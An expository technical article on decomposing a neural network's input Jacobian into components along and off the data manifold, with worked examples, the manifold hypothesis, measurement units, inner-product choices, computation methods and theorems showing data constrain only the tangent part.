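# Splitting a neural network's input sensitivity into directions along and off the data manifold

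## Background: Jacobians, data manifolds and why sensitivity has directions

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. This depends on the direction of the change. A photograph can change because the object in it turns a little or because random noise alters the pixels, and a network may respond strongly to one change and hardly at all to the other, even when the two are equally large. Real data occupy very little of the space of possible inputs, and only a few directions from any photograph lead to other realistic photographs. To study how a network responds to each kind of direction, researchers split its sensitivity into a part along the data manifold, the surface near which the data lie, and a part pointing away from it.

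### The Jacobian and its size

A network that classifies images is a function f that maps d pixel values to a score for each of a few categories. Adding a small vector v to the input x changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. The approximation improves as v shrinks. For a single output, J has one row, the input gradient.

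For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂², x₁² + x₂) has a Jacobian J with rows (1, 2x₂) and (2x₁, 1). At the input (1, 1), the rows are (1, 2) and (2, 1). A small step in the direction (1, 1) changes the output by three times the length of the step, while a small step in the perpendicular direction (1, −1) changes it by the length of the step. The Jacobian depends on the input, so these sensitivities can change from point to point. At (0, 0), J is the identity matrix, and a small step in any direction changes the output by the length of the step.

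Two numbers commonly measure the size of J. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1) = √10, or about 3.16. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which J stretches any input direction, here 3. The singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular input directions (3 and 1 in the example), and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, here 9 + 1 = 10. The squared responses to any d perpendicular unit steps have the same total, so we can divide that total between groups of directions.

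The Frobenius norm has long been used to measure sensitivity. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review, describes a training method that penalises the squared Frobenius norm of a network's Jacobian to make the network's internal features less sensitive to small input changes. Both the norm and the penalty treat all directions equally.

### Manifolds, tangent space and normal space

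A 64 × 64 pixel image of a white letter L on a black background is a point in a network's 4,096-dimensional input space. If the letter can only slide sideways, slide up and down, and turn, three numbers determine the image. As those numbers vary, the images trace out a curved three-dimensional surface inside that space.

Such a surface is a manifold, a smooth set that looks like flat space near each of its points. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives the standard definitions. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of coordinates needed to describe the manifold near a point, and the ambient dimension d is the number of coordinates of the surrounding space. For the moving L, k = 3 and d = 4,096.

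Shifting the L very slightly to the right, subtracting the original picture and dividing by the size of the shift gives a direction along this manifold. This direction is a vector of 4,096 numbers, positive at the edges the letter is moving into, negative at the edges it is leaving, and zero everywhere else. Vertical movement and rotation each give another vector. All combinations of these three vectors make up the tangent space at that picture, the flat three-dimensional space that best fits the manifold there. The normal space is everything perpendicular to the tangent space and has d − k = 4,093 dimensions.

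Brightening one pixel in the black background, well away from the letter, is a purely normal change, because all three tangent vectors are zero at that pixel. Brightening the whole letter is also a normal change, because every L in this family is equally bright. If the family also included changes in lighting, k would be 4 and the same brightening would be a tangent change. Whether a direction is tangent or normal therefore depends on the data, not the network.

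According to *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011), families of images with sharp edges are not differentiable, so a flat approximation is inaccurate even over a small neighbourhood. Shifting such an image by a small amount ε changes a strip of width ε at full contrast. The distance between the two images therefore grows like √ε instead of ε, and dividing by the shift, as above, gives no finite limit. Blurring the edges removes this problem, so the L in the example should be taken as slightly blurred.

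### Principal component analysis

The oldest way of fitting a low-dimensional surface to data is principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a flat one. Take n data points x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄ and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix are perpendicular directions in input space, called the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, drawn through the mean, span the k-dimensional flat surface with the smallest total squared distance to the data points. If the data lie exactly on such a surface, the remaining d − k eigenvalues are zero, and if the data lie near it, those eigenvalues are small.

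PCA uses one tangent space for the whole dataset, which is a serious restriction when the data is curved. If the L fits inside an 8 × 8 square, it has 64 positions that don't overlap, and the pictures of it in those positions are mutually perpendicular vectors. A flat surface needs at least 63 dimensions to contain them all, even though three numbers describe every picture in the family. The usual remedy is local PCA, which applies PCA only to a point and its nearest neighbours. The manifold is nearly flat in that small region, so the leading eigenvectors approximate the tangent space.

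### The manifold hypothesis

Real photographs are not generated from a few known parameters, so for them the existence of a manifold is an assumption. This assumption, called the manifold hypothesis, is that real-world data in high-dimensional spaces concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension. Bengio and colleagues allow data points to lie off the manifold, provided that their density falls off sharply away from it. They also allow the manifold to consist of several disconnected pieces with different intrinsic dimensions.

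Data alone cannot settle whether the manifold hypothesis is true. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that a sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through every point of any finite dataset, so the dataset itself has no intrinsic dimension. Only the support, the set from which the data-generating process draws its points, has one. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, shows that with repeated noisy measurements of each point, and an outside guarantee that no part of the support is too thinly populated, one can certify at a stated confidence level that some smooth manifold lies close to the support. This does not imply that the support is itself a manifold.

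Images nonetheless offer considerable support for the manifold hypothesis. In *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, Jones and Lanners (2026) point out that a natural image can still look natural after its background is recoloured, whereas random changes to the pixels only add noise. For *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a model on ImageNet photographs to assign a probability to any 64 × 64 greyscale image. They estimated that about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible images are of this kind. This tiny fraction does not by itself show that natural images occupy a low-dimensional set, because a solid cube with all 4,096 dimensions takes up the same share of the space if it covers about 7% of the brightness range in every pixel.

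Estimates of intrinsic dimension provide more direct evidence. Many estimators rely on the fact that the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows like rᵏ, where k is the intrinsic dimension. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested several estimators on 698 images of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. The camera position varied in two ways and the lighting in one, so k should be 3, but seven estimators gave values from 3.5 to 26. On handwritten images of the digit 1, with 784 pixels and an expected dimension of 8 to 11, the same seven gave values from 7.9 to 85. An eighth estimator often gave values close to the number of pixels, and for that one they quoted previously published figures from an adapted version.

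Most of these numbers are far below the pixel counts, as the hypothesis predicts, but they disagree by a factor of seven or more on the same images. The evidence therefore supports a low dimension much better than it supports any particular k. Estimates for more varied collections call for further caution, because Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that popular estimators based on neighbour distances fall short of the true dimension, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They also describe the hypothesis as still under debate.

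Image generators offer more indirect support. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), a network working on patches of 768 numbers succeeded at predicting clean images but failed badly at predicting a noisy quantity, which spreads over all the dimensions. With patches of 48 numbers, both versions worked. This fits the idea that clean images form a low-dimensional set, but the experiment tested what a network of a certain size can easily predict and did not measure dimension.

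### Where the hypothesis strains

Noise is the most common problem. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) filmed scale-model landscapes at six light levels, with the frames aligned pixel by pixel so that only the lighting and camera noise differed. The estimated dimension was between 2 and 3 in the reference light and under a simulated full moon, but rose to about 20 under a crescent moon and to between 31 and 36 on an overcast, moonless night. Noise gives the manifold a thickness, and at distances shorter than that thickness the data look like a solid. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it fills all d dimensions, so even 36 is far too low as a literal count. The dimension of noisy data is therefore meaningful only at a stated distance scale.

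The dimension can also differ from place to place. A handwritten 1, for example, probably has a different number of ways to vary than a handwritten 8. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) found that dimension estimates varied widely between classes in five of the six image datasets they examined. The exception was a set of photographed house numbers.

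Guth and colleagues found that local dimension varies between individual images, which is harder to reconcile with the usual picture of a low-dimensional manifold. They estimated the dimension around an image from how much noise an ideal denoising network could not remove. It was low for images with a small object on a blank background, but close to the full 4,096 for densely textured images, even at fairly large noise levels. The measurement is less informative at very small noise levels, because pixel values are discrete and their model reaches full dimension there by construction. But the differences between images persist well above those levels, and an image with nearly full-dimensional surroundings has almost no normal space.

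The data may also form several separate pieces. Brown and colleagues tested this with generators that turn random numbers into images by a continuous function. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so a single generator has to produce in-between images that belong to no class. They compared one generator for a whole dataset with separate generators for each class, using the same total amount of computation. The separate generators made better images on two sets of small greyscale pictures and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Splitting the data at random instead of by class made the results worse on those three datasets, which suggests that the gain did not come from the extra parameters. The comparison was inconclusive on images of house numbers, and the single generator did better on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class.

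Separate pieces cause little trouble for splitting sensitivity, because a tangent space is local and each piece can have its own. Pieces that cross are harder to handle, because there is no single tangent space where they meet. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) considers data near a union of manifolds that may intersect and may differ in dimension, and calls the places where they meet singular points. Under its assumptions singular points have zero probability, but a data point can still lie close to one. Jones and Lanners argue that the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. Three lines that meet in a Y are low-dimensional but don't form a manifold, and a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold of very high dimension. In their view, most real data have branches and varying dimension, and people who invoke the hypothesis usually mean only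 that the data are low-dimensional. Splitting a Jacobian also requires a usable tangent space at the particular input, at some chosen scale.

### Why one number is not enough

Where such a tangent space exists, a small step along it leads to another plausible input. In the face-image example from *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025), moving along the manifold changes the pose or expression, but the result is still a face. A step in a normal direction leads to an input that does not occur in the data.

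How a network should respond to a tangent step depends on its task. A network that identifies the letter should give the same output when the L slides or turns, while one that reports the letter's angle must change its output when the L turns. Neither task determines how the network should respond to one stray bright pixel in the background, since no picture in the family has one.

The norm of the Jacobian does not distinguish these cases. Suppose that the data for the two-input function lie along the line x₁ = x₂. At the input (1, 1), a small step along the line changes the output by three times the step's length, and a small step perpendicular to the line changes it by the step's length. If the data instead lie along x₁ + x₂ = 2, which passes through the same point, the factor is 1 along the data and 3 off them. The function and its Jacobian are the same in both cases, and so are the Frobenius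 norm of √10 and the largest singular value of 3. Distinguishing the cases requires the tangent projection P, the matrix that keeps the tangent part of a vector and removes the normal part. It splits the Jacobian into two pieces, JP and J(I − P).

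## Defining the split and its units

To write the tangent projection P as a matrix, take k perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space and make them the columns of a d × k matrix B. Then P = BBᵀ. This matrix is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. The matrix I − P keeps the normal part of a vector. Because P and I − P add up to the identity,

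J = JP + J(I − P).

For a small step v, the first term gives the response to v's tangent part and the second gives the response to its normal part. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, split the Jacobians between the layers of language models in the same way.

### Which measures of size add up

The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts add up to that of the whole:

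‖J‖² = ‖JP‖² + ‖J(I − P)‖².

The proof uses the fact that the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix A is the trace of AAᵀ. Expanding the squared norm of JP + J(I − P) gives the two terms on the right plus twice the trace of JP(I − P)Jᵀ. This cross term vanishes because P(I − P) = P − P² = 0. The result is Pythagoras' theorem applied to each row of J. The tangent energy fraction, ‖JP‖²/‖J‖², therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the normal energy fraction is the remainder. Some papers instead report the length fraction, the square root of the energy fraction. The tangent and normal length fractions generally do not add up to 1.

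Largest singular values obey only bounds. If σ is the largest singular value of J, and σ_T and σ_N are those of its tangent and normal parts, then

max(σ_T, σ_N) ≤ σ ≤ √(σ_T² + σ_N²).

The lower bound holds because unit steps include unit tangent steps and unit normal steps. For the upper bound, any unit step can be written as a times a unit tangent vector plus b times a unit normal vector, with a² + b² = 1. J stretches this step by at most |a|σ_T + |b|σ_N, which is at most √(σ_T² + σ_N²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

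The Jacobian with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) from the background section has a largest singular value of 3. If the data lie along x₁ = x₂, its two parts have largest singular values of 3 and 1, and the lower bound is exact. If the data run parallel to the x₁ axis, both parts have a largest singular value of √5, and 3 falls between the bounds of 2.24 and 3.16. The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts add up to 10 in both cases (9 + 1 and 5 + 5).

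### An example on the circle

Suppose the data cover the unit circle in the plane and a network computes f = 4x₁ + 3x₂. Its input gradient is (4, 3) everywhere, with length 5. At the point (1, 0), the tangent direction is (0, 1) and the normal direction is (1, 0). The tangent part of the gradient is (0, 3), with length 3, and the normal part is (4, 0), with length 4. The tangent part's length fraction is 3/5 = 0.6, and its energy fraction is 9/25 = 0.36.

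The tangent part can also be found by differentiating f along a curve on the manifold. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) defines a tangent vector as the velocity, at the point, of a smooth curve on the manifold that passes through it. The curve (cos θ, sin θ) passes through (1, 0) at θ = 0 with velocity (0, 1). Along this curve, f equals 4 cos θ + 3 sin θ, whose derivative at θ = 0 is 3.

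The split varies around the circle here even though the gradient is constant. At (0.8, 0.6), the gradient points straight out of the circle, so the energy fraction is 0. A quarter turn away, at (−0.6, 0.8), the gradient runs along the circle, so the fraction is 1.

### Total and per-direction sensitivity

The norms of JP and J(I − P) are totals over all the directions in each space. The circle has one tangent and one normal direction, but the images of the moving letter L have 3 tangent directions and 4,093 normal ones. The normal total can then be large even if the network hardly responds to any single normal direction. Dividing by the number of directions gives the per-direction sensitivities:

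tangent: √(‖JP‖²/k), normal: √(‖J(I − P)‖²/(d − k)).

Each sensitivity is the root-mean-square response to a unit step in a random direction within its space. For a random unit tangent vector u, the average of uuᵀ is P/k, so the average of ‖Ju‖² is tr(JPJᵀ)/k = ‖JP‖²/k. The same argument works for the normal space.

The two units can rank the tangent and normal parts in opposite orders. Suppose the squared tangent norm for the moving L is 30 and the squared normal norm is 4,093. In total units, the normal part is much larger, and the tangent energy fraction is 0.7%. Per direction, the tangent sensitivity is larger, at √10 (about 3.2) compared with 1 for the normal sensitivity. Two researchers with the same Jacobian could therefore disagree about whether the network responds mainly to changes along the manifold or off it, because they used different units.

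The totals are equal when the energy fraction is 1/2, and the per-direction sensitivities are equal when it is k/d, the average fraction for a gradient pointing in a random direction. The rankings disagree whenever the fraction lies between these two values, as it does at layer 20 of the language model Qwen-2.5 7B. Mackey and colleagues report a length fraction of 0.511 there, with a tangent space for which √(k/d) is 0.337. Squaring these numbers gives the tangent part 26% of the energy and 11% of the directions. The normal total is larger, but the per-direction sensitivity is about 1.7 times higher in the tangent space.

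Total sensitivity is the right unit for measuring the network's response to noise that enters every input coordinate equally, while sensitivity per direction is the right unit for comparing responses to steps of equal length.

Both are averages, so they can hide differences between tangent directions. A network that reports the angle of the L, for example, should respond to some tangent directions much more than to others. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, preserve these differences by averaging the k × k matrix BᵀJᵀJB over the data. The trace of this matrix divided by k is the squared per-direction sensitivity, which they call "total expected sensitivity". Dividing the matrix by its trace leaves only the distribution of sensitivity over directions. They also point out that the choice of basis doesn't matter as long as it spans the same subspace. Rotating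 the columns of B among themselves leaves P unchanged.

### Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give two definitions based on the split, both for a single output f with input gradient g. The first concerns noise. Let u be a random noise vector and let u_off = (I − P)u be its normal part. Then f has relative off-manifold robustness ρ₁ if

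E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁,

where E denotes the average over the noise. The second definition concerns the gradient alone. The function has on-manifold gradient alignment ρ₂ if

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂.

Smaller values mean a more robust function in the first definition and a gradient closer to the manifold's tangent space in the second. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate, the two ratios are equal in the limit as σ goes to 0.

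The proof starts from the approximation f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ gᵀu, which holds for small noise u. The average square of gᵀu is gᵀE[uuᵀ]g, which equals σ²‖g‖² because E[uuᵀ] = σ²I. The normal part of the noise, u_off, has covariance σ²(I − P)(I − P)ᵀ = σ²(I − P), so the average square of gᵀu_off is σ²gᵀ(I − P)g = σ²‖(I − P)g‖². If g is nonzero, dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ‖(I − P)g‖²/‖g‖², the ratio in the second definition. For a network with several outputs, the same argument works with J in place of gᵀ.

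Both ratios are therefore 1 minus the tangent energy fraction, or 0.64 in the circle example. The definitions use total units because isotropic noise has the same variance in each of the d − k normal directions and the ratio sums their effects. As Srinivas and colleagues note, a bound of ρ₁ limits the normal effect to ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁) times the tangent effect. The normal effect is guaranteed to be smaller only if ρ₁ is below 1/2.

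Their experiments on trained classifiers, however, make a per-direction comparison between tangent and normal steps of the same fixed length. For small colour images with 3,072 input values, they estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space. If a network responded equally to tangent and normal steps of equal length, ρ₁ would be 2,944/3,072, or about 0.96. For ρ₁ to fall to 1/2, the response to a normal step would have to be about a fifth of the response to a tangent step. A network can therefore be more robust off the manifold in such an experiment and still have a ρ₁ close to 1.

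### Directions and locations

The normal part of the Jacobian describes how the network's output changes when a small step from a data point leaves the manifold. It does not describe how the network behaves at inputs already far from the data, though people often use "off-manifold" for both.

*The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) studies functions that depend on an input only through the nearest point on the manifold. Such a function has no normal sensitivity, even at inputs off the manifold, because moving straight towards or away from the surface doesn't change the nearest point. For example, consider a function on the plane whose value at each input is 4x₁ + 3x₂ evaluated at the nearest point of the unit circle. At (1, 0) its tangent derivative is 3. At (1.5, 0) the same change of angle requires a step 1.5 times as long, so the derivative falls to 2, and at (0.5, 0) it rises to 6. Curvature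 rescales the tangent derivative away from the circle, but the normal derivative is 0 at all three points. The linear function 4x₁ + 3x₂ itself has a normal sensitivity of 4 at the data point (1, 0).

Some studies compare locations on and off the manifold rather than directions of movement from an input. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. Tiwari and Konidaris compared how densely these regions are packed on and off a manifold of generated face images.

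*Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) uses the matrices P and I − P to split the displacement from a point on the manifold to an observed neural state, without using a network's derivative. The paper also divides the normal part of the displacement into a change of gain, which scales the whole pattern up or down, and a remainder. Brightening the moving L would count as a change of gain, while brightening one background pixel would fall into the remainder.

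### Small steps and finite steps

A Jacobian describes a network's response to infinitesimal steps, but experiments use finite ones. If the manifold has curvature κ in the direction of a tangent step of length ε, the step ends about κε²/2 away from the manifold. From (1, 0) on the unit circle, where κ = 1, a tangent step of length 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), about 0.005 outside the circle. The step raises the function 4x₁ + 3x₂ by 0.300, while moving the same distance along the circle raises it by 0.280. The difference of 0.02 is the normal sensitivity, 4, times the gap of 0.005.

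The difference matters when researchers use neighbouring data points to approximate tangent steps. Let T be the sensitivity in the tangent direction of travel and N the sensitivity in the normal direction towards which the manifold bends. The tangent response, Tε, equals the extra normal response, Nκε²/2, when ε = 2T/(κN). This distance is 1.5 on the circle, but only 0.02 when κ = 1 and N = 100T. If two data points are farther apart than this, the change in output between them mostly reflects normal sensitivity, even though both points lie on the manifold.

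A long normal step can end at another data point. For example, a normal step of length 2 from (1, 0) through the centre of the circle ends at (−1, 0), which is also in the data. For this reason, Srinivas and colleagues note that extending their result to larger noise would require assumptions about the manifold's curvature. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is also constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries, so a finite step that crosses several regions mixes several Jacobians.

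### Logits and probabilities

A classifier usually computes one score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities yᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The split can be applied to either the logits or the probabilities, with different results.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the derivative of the probability of class c with respect to logit i is y_c(1 − y_c) when i = c and −y_c·yᵢ otherwise. These derivatives are all close to zero when the network is nearly certain of its answer. With two classes and a probability of 0.999 for one, each has a size of about 0.001. Both parts of the probabilities' Jacobian thus shrink as the network becomes more confident, so comparing two networks' sensitivities partly compares their confidence. With two classes, the energy fraction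 avoids this scaling because the gradient of either probability is a multiple of the gradient of z₁ − z₂, and the multiple cancels.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that individual logit gradients are meaningless on their own. Adding the same function of the input to every logit adds that function's gradient to every logit's gradient, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged.

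Suppose a two-class network has logits z₁ = 4x₁ + 3x₂ and z₂ = 0. At (1, 0) on the circle, the energy fraction of z₁ is 0.36. Subtracting 4x₁ from both logits gives z₁ = 3x₂, with a fraction of 1. Adding 96x₁ to both original logits instead gives z₁ = 100x₁ + 3x₂, with a fraction below 0.001. The fraction changes even though all three networks give the same probabilities for every input. Splitting differences between logits avoids this problem, since z₁ − z₂ is 4x₁ + 3x₂ in all three networks. Splitting log-probabilities, or logits with their mean subtracted, also avoids it.

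Some papers use more than one kind of output. Srinivas and colleagues develop their theory for networks that output probabilities, but they compare the input gradients of pre-softmax outputs with those of image generators.

### The subspace to which the network responds

A classifier also defines a subspace of its own at each input, and it is easy to confuse this subspace with the data's tangent space. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, start from what they call the local data matrix,

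M = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ,

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and the gradients are with respect to the input. For a small step v, the change in the predicted distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to vᵀMv. Steps with Mv = 0 leave the prediction unchanged to this order. The directions perpendicular to all such steps form the row space of the Jacobian of the log-probabilities, which consists of all combinations of the gradients ∇log pᵢ.

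The probabilities add up to 1, so Σ pᵢ∇log pᵢ = Σ ∇pᵢ = 0, and the gradients are linearly dependent. With C classes, this subspace therefore has at most C − 1 dimensions. This limit is 9 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and 999 for ImageNet classifiers with 150,528 input values.

Grementieri and Fioresi prove that for a ReLU network with a softmax output, these subspaces fit together as the tangent spaces of a surface if they have the same dimension at every point. This is plausible because the differences between the gradients of the logits span the subspace, and those gradients are constant within each linear region of the network, so the surface is flat inside each region.

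To test the idea, Grementieri and Fioresi followed these surfaces for a digit classifier they had only partially trained, because they expected the dimension to vary once training had converged. They could connect pairs of test images by paths within one surface. Steps perpendicular to the surface turned a digit into noise, while the network still gave its original answer with high confidence. But the surface also contained ambiguous shapes and figures resembling letters, and they distinguish it from the manifold of images that are meaningful to people.

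The network's subspace cannot replace the data's tangent space in the split. The log-probabilities have no sensitivity perpendicular to the network's subspace, so using it for P would give a tangent energy fraction of 1 for any classifier whose output varies at all. In the circle example, if f is the difference between two logits, the network's subspace at (1, 0) is the line along (4, 3), while the data's tangent space is the line along (0, 1). The length fraction is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between these lines. For any single output, the length fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space.

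### The choice of inner product

The derivative along a tangent vector t is the limit of (f(x + εt) − f(x))/ε as ε goes to 0. Computing it requires no lengths or angles. But a normal direction is perpendicular to the manifold, so defining one requires choosing an inner product for the input space.

The gradient also depends on the choice of inner product. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) defines the gradient of f as the vector whose inner product with any vector u equals the derivative of f along u. If the inner product of v and w is vᵀGw for some positive-definite matrix G, the gradient is G⁻¹ times the vector of partial derivatives. The paper gives the example of a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map, and who would choose a different route if the map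 were sheared. Changing units can also change the gradient. *Objectivity in continuum mechanics, an introduction* (2023) notes that observers working in feet and in metres agree on a function's differential but not on its gradient.

Shearing the coordinates in the circle example changes the split, even though the data and the function stay the same. If we record each input as (x₁, x₁ + x₂) instead of (x₁, x₂) and use the ordinary dot product on the new coordinates, we are choosing the matrix G with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The tangent vector at (1, 0) is still (0, 1), with length 1, and the derivative along it is still 3. But the unit vector perpendicular to it is now (1, −1) in the old coordinates, and f changes along that vector at the rate 4 − 3 = 1. The normal part therefore falls from 4 to 1, and the energy fraction rises from 0.36 to 0.9.

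Ordinary preprocessing can also change the split. Dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation stretches some input directions more than others, and it can change the length of a tangent vector. The norm of JP therefore also depends on the inner product, and only the derivative along a fixed tangent vector is independent of it.

For a general inner product matrix G, Mackey and colleagues use the projection P = B(BᵀGB)⁻¹BᵀG. They compared several choices of G on the language model LLaMA-3.2 3B. For each, they used averaged tangent or normal parts of Jacobians to read off which words the model's internal state made likely, and recorded the rank of the expected word. With the ordinary inner product, the average median rank was 93 for the tangent part and 33 for the normal part, where lower is better. An inner product that gives more weight to rarely varying directions changed these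 to 266 and 23. Another, based on the average effect of a step on the model's output probabilities, gave 125 and 136. A claim about which part carries more information therefore needs to specify the inner product.

### Computing the split

With the ordinary inner product, JP and JB have the same norm, so the squared tangent norm is the sum of ‖Jtᵢ‖² over the k columns tᵢ of B. Computing this sum doesn't require the d × d matrix P. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes each Jtᵢ without constructing J, by propagating tᵢ through the network layer by layer along with the input. *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026), for example, computes such products along chosen directions with the PyTorch function torch.func.jvp.

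The columns of B must be perpendicular unit vectors. The moving L has three natural tangent vectors, one each for sideways movement, vertical movement and rotation. These generally have different lengths, and measuring the rotation in degrees instead of radians makes the rotation vector about 57 times shorter. The three vectors therefore need to be orthonormalised before they can form the columns of B, for example by the Gram–Schmidt procedure.

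Computing the full norm requires the input gradient of every output. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of one output, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, so a network with C outputs needs C backward passes. Subtracting the squared tangent norm from the squared full norm gives the squared normal norm. In the circle example, the single forward-mode product gives a tangent norm of 3 and the full norm is 5, so the squared normal norm is 25 − 9 = 16.

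If the network has only a few outputs, the backward passes already supply all of J, and multiplying it by B takes less compute than running k further products. Forward-mode products are more useful when there are more outputs than tangent directions. In that case, random probes can estimate the full norm, because the average of ‖Ju‖² is ‖J‖² when u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret use the same method, known as Hutchinson's estimator, for matrices of second derivatives.

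Subtraction becomes unreliable when the full norm is only an estimate and the normal part is small. With 100 probes, the standard error of the squared norm can be as high as 14%, so if the normal part makes up 5% of the squared norm, the subtraction can give a negative number. A better method in this case is to remove the tangent part of each probe first, by replacing u with u − B(Bᵀu), and then average the squared responses. This estimates the squared normal norm directly.

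## Why the data fix the tangent part but not the normal part

A trained network has a definite Jacobian at each input, which the tangent projection splits into a tangent part and a normal part. The data constrain these parts differently. If two smooth functions agree everywhere on the manifold, the tangent parts of their Jacobians are equal there, but the normal parts can differ by any amount.

### Two functions that agree on the manifold

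Let f and g be smooth functions that agree everywhere on the manifold, and let h = g − f. Since h is zero on the manifold, its derivative along any smooth curve in the manifold is also zero. The velocities of these curves at a point make up the tangent space there, so the derivative of h is zero in every tangent direction. The Jacobians of f and g therefore have the same tangent part at every point on the manifold.

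This argument doesn't extend to normal steps, because h can take any values off the manifold. On the unit circle, for example, |x|² = 1, so c(|x|² − 1)/2 is zero for every constant c. Adding this term to 4x₁ + 3x₂ leaves all outputs on the circle unchanged. The term's gradient is cx, which on the circle is c times the outward unit normal. At (1, 0), the tangent derivative of the sum is still 3, but the normal derivative is 4 + c. Choosing c = −4 removes the normal part and raises the tangent energy fraction from 0.36 to 1, while a large positive c brings the fraction close to 0.

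A constant c shifts the normal derivative by the same amount at every point of the circle. With c = −4, the normal derivative at (0.8, 0.6) falls from 5 to 1. Replacing c with the function −(4x₁ + 3x₂) makes the normal derivative zero everywhere on the circle and gives the function (4x₁ + 3x₂)(3 − |x|²)/2.

The images of the moving letter L allow the same change. All images in the family are equally bright, so the pixel values of each add up to the same constant b. Adding c(x₁ + … + x_d − b) to a network's output changes the response to brightening the letter, but doesn't change the output for any image in the family.

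Taking differences between logits does not remove this ambiguity, because a difference can also contain a function that is zero on the manifold.

### The general theorems

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Their theorem applies to a smooth manifold that is properly embedded in the input space, which implies that it contains all its limit points. Given any smooth function on the manifold and a smoothly varying choice of normal vector at each point, there is a smooth function on the whole input space that equals the given function on the manifold and whose gradient there has the chosen vectors as its normal parts.

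The condition about limit points rules out cases such as a line segment without its endpoints. The function 1/t is smooth on the segment 0 < t < 1, but it grows without bound near t = 0, so no smooth function on the plane can extend it. In the main text, Anders and colleagues also require the normal vectors to form a conservative field, meaning the gradient of some function, but the proof in their appendix needs only smoothness. The extra condition excludes nothing, because applying the theorem to the zero function shows that every smooth choice of normal vectors is such a gradient.

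The proof first builds the function in small patches. Near any point of the manifold, one can choose coordinates so that the first k run along the manifold and the other d − k are zero on it. The local function is the chosen function of the first k coordinates plus the sum of the remaining coordinates, each multiplied by its chosen derivative. The proof then joins the local functions in a weighted average, with smooth weights that add up to 1 and vanish outside their own patches. The local functions all have the same value on the manifold, so the terms containing derivatives of the weights cancel there and the average keeps the chosen normal derivatives.

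Mackey and colleagues prove a related theorem about the normal part averaged over the data. The manifold must again be properly embedded, with k < d, and the network must be a smooth function f whose derivative has a finite average. Let R be any matrix with the same shape as the Jacobian such that Rv = 0 for every vector v that is tangent to the manifold at almost every data point. Then there is a smooth function g that agrees with f on the manifold and whose average normal part equals f's average normal part plus R.

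The condition on R is necessary because J(I − P) maps any vector that is tangent at every point to zero, so its average does too. The condition restricts R in all k tangent directions on a flat manifold, but only along the axis on a cylinder. On a circle, R can be any matrix, because no nonzero vector is tangent at almost every point.

The proof uses the matrix Q, the average of I − P over the data. By the theorem of Anders and colleagues, for any fixed matrix W we can add to f a function that is zero on the manifold and has the Jacobian W(I − P) there. This changes the average normal part by WQ. If we set W = RQ⁺, where Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q, the change equals R, provided that Rv = 0 whenever Qv = 0. To check this, suppose Qv = 0. Then vᵀQv, which is the average of ‖(I − P)v‖², is also zero, so v is tangent at almost every data point and the condition on R gives Rv = 0.

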